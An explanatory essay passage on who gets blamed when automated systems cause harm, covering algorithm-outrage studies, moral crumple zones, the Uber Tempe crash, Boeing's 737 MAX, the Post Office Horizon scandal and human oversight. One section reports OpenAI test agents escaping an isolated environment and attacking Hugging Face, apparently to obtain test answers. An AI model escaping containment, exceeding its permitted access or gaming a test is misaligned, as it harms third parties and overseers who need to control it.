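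Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people to choose who should decide about the surgery. Of these, 64 chose the doctor with advice from the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 4 chose the machine. The most popular option kept an accountable person, but also human judgement and the power to reject bad advice. To isolate accountability, an experimenter would have to keep the decision-making the same and change only who is accountable for it. For example, everyone could read about the same autonomous system, but only some would be told that a named doctor would lose her licence if it made a serious mistake.

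Another of Bigman and Gray's experiments measured how strongly people prefer a human decision-maker. When the doctor and the machine each had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the machine, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95%. Most participants were therefore willing to give up a doctor they could blame in exchange for a 20-point higher success rate, though 28% were not.

However, the comparison had to be obvious. Other participants, who read about only the doctor or only the machine, did not find either significantly more acceptable with a success rate of 95% than with one of 75%, even though they had all read that doctors average 75%.

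### Less outrage at an algorithm

The idea of a retribution gap assumes that people want to punish someone just as much when a machine does harm as when a person does. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) suggests that they want this less when a machine does the harm. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either a personnel specialist or a self-learning algorithm had given women lower scores. The researchers asked how outraged participants were at the discriminatory *actions*, in case they thought it made no sense to be angry at an algorithm.

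Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did (*d* of about 0.4). The researchers enlarged their sample from 240 to about 800 after the first result fell short of statistical significance, which makes a false positive more likely. But they found the same pattern in five other studies, including one of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, where the difference was smaller (*d* of about 0.26). People seem to have been less outraged at the algorithm mainly because they thought it was less motivated by prejudice.

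This finding is evidence against the idea that blame explains the distrust of machines. If having nobody to punish frustrated people, they should have been at least as angry about the algorithm as about a human. Instead, people seem to be less angry when there is no culprit. An average of 61 is still a lot of outrage, but some of it may have been directed at the people behind the algorithm. In another of the studies, participants were angrier when the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexism.

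A company could benefit from this, since participants in the last study were less likely to find it legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. But the company also gets less credit when things go well. A company that hired unusually many women received a positive rating of 42 out of 100 when its algorithm was responsible, compared with 51 when its specialist was.

The evidence about prejudice is mixed. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported four studies with 1,252 people in which participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the difference isn't explained by a disagreement between rival research groups. Whether using an algorithm reduces people's anger may depend on details of the scenario that nobody has yet identified.

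Lower outrage also doesn't mean acceptance. In another experiment, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were at the company itself, before and after learning about the discrimination. Outrage rose from 11 to 60 with a human specialist and from 24 to 65 with an algorithm, and the final levels did not differ significantly. The increase was smaller with the algorithm only because people had objected to its use from the start, before there was any harm to blame anyone for.

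## What happens when institutions look for a person to blame?

After a serious accident involving a machine, prosecutors, courts and employers may have to decide whom to hold responsible. Their decisions can end someone's career or send them to prison, unlike the judgments of participants in an experiment. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person closest to the machine often takes the blame.

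### The nearest human

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no instrument that directly showed how much water was left. The available readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

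The operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives two reasons why the nearest operator attracts blame. Her failure to step in is the easiest part of the accident to see, and she is often the easiest person to sue. The path model suggests a third reason, which is that investigators can find an operator's duty in her job description but may need a year to establish what she could see and do.

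Official rules can have the same effect. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for a flight, even if the autopilot does most of the flying. Regulators certify autopilots on the assumption that a pilot will take over when necessary. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected as designed, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had worked by the standards of its certification, so Elish argues that only the pilots could count as having failed. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this appeared only in the second half of a typical news report.

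Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no radiation. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to examine the machine.

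Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators get more blame than they deserve. An operator in a moral crumple zone may also have done something wrong.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was there to watch the road and take over if necessary.

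The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in its 2019 final report that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent but waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. Vasquez heard a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

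Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, the braking system prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Uber controlled how the car recognised people, when it braked and what information it gave the driver. Vasquez could not tell that the software was failing to identify Herzberg, but she could have seen her by watching the road. The NTSB concluded that Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down at her phone, and the police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

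Within about a week of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

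*What's my role?* (2024) uses the accident report and the court case to map who was responsible for what. It treats Vasquez as blameworthy for failing to monitor the road, but also traces the crash to Uber, where staff felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage to check whether they were paying attention. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

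Vasquez was at fault for looking away, but her case is still a good example of a moral crumple zone. Hers was the only conviction, even though the company had made several decisions that left Herzberg's life dependent on one bored person's attention.

### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

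Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. They also had to hire an expert to recover crash data that Tesla said it could not find. McGee could not see the road or what the car had detected, and Tesla had much better access to the evidence afterwards.

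In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the company owed about $243 million in total.

The award may be overturned or reduced on appeal. In July 2026, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese news report citing the website Electrek, described a brief filed by the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. They asked a federal appeals court to overturn the award or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $130 million. They argued that such large awards discourage useful innovation.

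McGee and Vasquez both looked away from the road, but the two courts faced different legal questions. The Arizona court could consider only Vasquez's guilt because prosecutors had charged nobody else. The Miami jurors could assign most of the fault to McGee and still find that the company had contributed to the crash.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing had persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes.

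In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The crew were fighting a system nobody had told them about. Boeing then sent airlines a procedure for handling the problem. In March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

Some people blamed the crews. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said in April 2019 that pilots had not completely followed the procedures. At a hearing the next month, Congressman Sam Graves said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Indonesia's investigators later listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. They included the reliance on a single sensor, the missing information about MCAS, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency.

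Prosecutors eventually looked beyond the pilots and charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement in return for deferred prosecution.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, who had advised the FAA on pilot training and the contents of the manual. Reuters (2022) reported that the Justice Department said senior management did not facilitate the misconduct. A jury acquitted Forkner in March 2022. According to Flying, one juror suggested it was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". Richard Reed, a former FAA safety engineer, calls Forkner a scapegoat, although "certainly not innocent", in AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*.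 Forkner wasn't the nearest operator, since he was on the ground, but he was more directly connected than anyone above him to the documents that prosecutors could show a jury.

Many of the victims' families wanted more senior people to face trial. Cassell (2024), a lawyer for some of them, wrote a letter asking the Justice Department to prosecute Boeing and the executives responsible, and to seek a fine of up to $24.8 billion. PBS's *Family of people killed in 2 Boeing Max crashes* (2024) reports that the letter named Muilenburg. ABC News' *A father who lost 2 sons in a Boeing Max crash* reports that some relatives also wanted charges against Muilenburg's successor, David Calhoun, who had been on the board at the time. The families also wanted safety improvements. Cassell suggested that the court could suspend part of the fine if Boeing spent the money on safety, and relatives pressed Congress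 and the FAA to make flying safer.

The families did not get a trial. In May 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected a plea deal that December, and in May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and took steps to improve. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although FlightGlobal reports that he agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". According to the Texas Lawbook, he also called the government's worries about losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing had already signed a confession.

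The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*). It held that prosecutors had consulted them adequately and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. The court refused a rehearing on 22 May, and its decision took effect on 18 June, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors can revive the charge only if Boeing breaches the new agreement. The families can still win compensation. In 2026, a jury awarded $29 million to the relatives of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

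In its March opinion, the Fifth Circuit attributed both crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. This explanation treats the pilots' lack of knowledge as the cause and leaves out the sensors and the design of the software. It doesn't blame the pilots, since Boeing was the reason they were unfamiliar with the changes.

### The Post Office convictions

In the British Post Office scandal, courts punished people for losses that in many cases had never occurred. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu Services, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches as independent businesses, were liable for money that went missing through their carelessness or error, but the Post Office held them responsible for repaying any shortfall that Horizon showed. Many could not find out what had caused the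 shortfall. They had no access to the records of software faults and could not see that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data, and the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them. One was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. Before her trial, her lawyers repeatedly asked for records of problems with Horizon and received only some of them. In 2010 a jury found her guilty of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

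A change in the law made these cases easier for prosecutors to win. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament removed this requirement, so courts could presume that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant could challenge this with evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of it. The person who ran the branch was the only remaining suspect if the computer was right and the money was not in the till.

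In 2019 a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, ruling that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose its problems. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more. The chair of the public inquiry, Wyn Williams, reported in July 2025 that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, had known or should have known that the early system could make errors. He also found a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. By then, police were investigating Post Office and Fujitsu staff, but they did not expect any trials before 2028.

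This is an extreme form of Elish's pattern, because the institution treated the technology as faultless and blamed the human. It is also a warning about any legal rule that presumes a machine is reliable, because in practice such a rule determines who is to blame before anyone has looked at the evidence.

### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face believes they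 were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

No employee had ordered the attack, and no one had a role like that of a pilot or safety driver, who can quickly take over the controls. OpenAI had built the test environment and decided how closely to monitor it. It was also the only organisation that could have watched the agents from the start, and the state alleges that it failed to do so adequately.

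On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, but no individuals. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

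The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might count violations very differently, but for a company of OpenAI's size, the orders could matter much more than the penalties.

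This case fits the path model, in which people who find nobody to blame near a harm look further back. With no operator nearby, the company's role was easier to see. One lawsuit can't show that institutions will usually look further back, but it gives some reason to doubt that machines acting on their own will leave nobody to hold responsible.

### Investigators who may not assign blame

Under international aviation rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. With these protections, witnesses should have less reason to hide their mistakes, and investigators can ask why a mistake was easy to make.

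The Tempe investigation shows what this can achieve. The NTSB examined Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving cars, neither of which came to trial. Before the NTSB published its final report, Uber had put a second person back in its test cars and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

But investigators still have to name causes, and readers can easily treat a cause as an accusation. The NTSB's probable cause statement for Tempe began with Vasquez's distraction and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. Michael Holloway and Chris Johnson found a similar pattern in reports on major American aviation accidents from 1996 to 2003. Human error was a primary cause of most of the accidents, while management or regulatory problems were more likely to appear as contributory causes. The official French report on Flight 447 was not supposed to assign blame either,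 yet Elish shows that American news outlets turned it into a story about pilots who lost control.

Commercial flying has become far safer over the decades in which investigators have been barred from assigning blame. Aircraft, training and navigation also improved, partly because of the investigators' recommendations, so nobody can say how much of the gain comes from the ban.

### Reporting without punishment

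In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA responded with a national reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations.

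This is an example of *just culture*, in which an organisation punishes gross negligence and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. A controller who misheard a pilot could report the mistake without being punished, but one who came to work drunk could still be punished.

In 2001, Denmark gave aviation staff confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported incidents. Air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 the year before. No plausible increase in errors could explain that jump, so controllers had almost certainly been leaving incidents unreported. Publicity for the scheme and easier ways to report may also have contributed.

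Reports improve safety only if someone acts on them. In November 2018, between the two MAX crashes, an American captain complained through NASA's system that the aircraft's manual was "almost criminally insufficient", but the MAX kept flying until after the second crash.

Just culture also leaves open who decides which mistakes are honest. An airline might call a pilot's error reckless when the pilot thinks the schedule made it inevitable. A bereaved family may see a confidential reporting scheme as a way for professionals to protect each other, so it might lose some of the public's trust even as it earns the trust of staff.

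### Payment without fault

New Zealand has had no-fault compensation for accidental injuries since 1974, and in return injured people gave up the right to sue for ordinary damages. The studies of road victims in Victoria suggest that many people still care who was at fault even when the answer doesn't affect their treatment.

New Zealand deals with that separately, through complaints to a health commissioner. Marie Bismark and colleagues examined complaints from patients injured by medical care and reported in 2006 that about half wanted changes to protect future patients. Many wanted an explanation or an apology, and far fewer wanted someone disciplined. People who complain are not typical patients, but their requests suggest that injured patients need more than no-fault compensation.

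The main objection is that people will take less care if they don't have to pay for the harm they cause. Several American states adopted no-fault car insurance in the 1970s, which allowed economists to test this. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that limits on drivers' liability had increased traffic deaths by several percent. David Loughran, in a 2001 study for RAND, found no significant effect on fatal accidents or on how carefully people drove. States chose whether to adopt these laws, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and their results depend on their assumptions. A small loss of deterrence is plausible, but drivers also have their own safety, their licences and the criminal law to think about.

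### A company named in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle in advance who is responsible for a crash. A company that wants approval for a self-driving feature must accept responsibility for how the car drives. While the feature is on, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If she has to take over, the car must give her enough time to respond, and she becomes responsible again only when that time has passed. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays an injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

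The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they need. A person the company has nominated can also be prosecuted. This could create a new moral crumple zone inside the company, with someone like Forkner in it. The danger is smaller if the nominated person has real authority over what the company tells regulators. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, so the Act combines two of the approaches.

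The law offers the most protection when a regulator has already decided that nobody needs to watch the road. Maria Keller would not have this immunity, because her car only assists her and she is legally its driver at all times. A safety driver in a test car like Vasquez's would normally have no immunity either, because the feature would not yet be approved.

The British government planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether it makes roads safer or increases trust in self-driving cars. Its main advantage is that the threat of a penalty falls on the company, which can reduce the risk because it controls the software, sees the data from every car and can fix a fault in all of them at once.

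The same reasoning weakens the general objection about deterrence. Punishing Vasquez may usefully discourage other safety drivers from looking at their phones, but it can't make software recognise a pedestrian, and the threat of punishment does little to keep drivers attentive after hours in which nothing has happened. A company that expects its operators to take the blame also has less reason to make its system safer. Punishing the Post Office could have strongly deterred bad prosecutions, but for about 20 years the punishment fell on its sub-postmasters. But large payments don't always deter companies. Boeing agreed to its $2.5 billion settlement in 2021 and, according to prosecutors, failed to keep its promises on compliance. This gives some support to the families' demand that individual executives face trial, which is partly an argument about deterrence.

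### An overseer who can only agree

Organisations often respond to worries about machines by keeping a "human in the loop" to approve what the machine does. This can help if the person notices errors and has the time, information and authority to correct them, but otherwise they may mainly be there to take the blame.

*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) makes the point mathematically by measuring an operator's causal responsibility as how much she contributes to the outcome beyond what the machine would have produced without her. Suppose that 95% of a control room's alarms signal a fault. Ignoring a fault costs $100,000, and a needless shutdown costs $10,000. The operator's check of the gauges is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a fault.

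Suppose an alarm sounds, but the operator's check suggests that nothing is wrong. Out of 100 alarms, 95 are real, and her check wrongly clears 19 of them. The other 5 are false, and her check correctly clears 4. So when her check contradicts the alarm, the alarm is still right in 19 cases out of 23, or about 83%. Ignoring it would cost an average of about $83,000, compared with about $1,700 for shutting down, so a sensible operator will obey every alarm. Although she can overrule the machine, she never has a good reason to, so by this measure her causal responsibility is zero.

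If a worker obeys a false alarm, her employer may still ask why she didn't use her judgement. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar case in medicine, where a chatbot recommends an unsuitable drug and the nurse who was supposed to check its advice gets the blame. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams, argues that operators may suffer moral injury if they take the blame for civilian deaths in which they felt like cogs in a machine.

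Many governments nevertheless rely on human overseers. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from research on automation that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He argued that the policies can make a flawed algorithm seem safe to use while shifting responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff.

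One way to test whether oversight is real is to measure how often the overseer changes the result and whether the changes improve it. If an overseer approves 10,000 recommendations in a row, the machine may be excellent, or the overseer may have no time to read them. Adding a few deliberate errors to the queue would help show which explanation is right.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) suggests that organisations should record what an operator could see when she approved a decision, not just that she approved it. Such a record could count against her as well as for her. In Tempe, it would have shown that Uber's software gave Vasquez no warning until a fifth of a second before the impact, but also that she could have looked at the road for several seconds before that.
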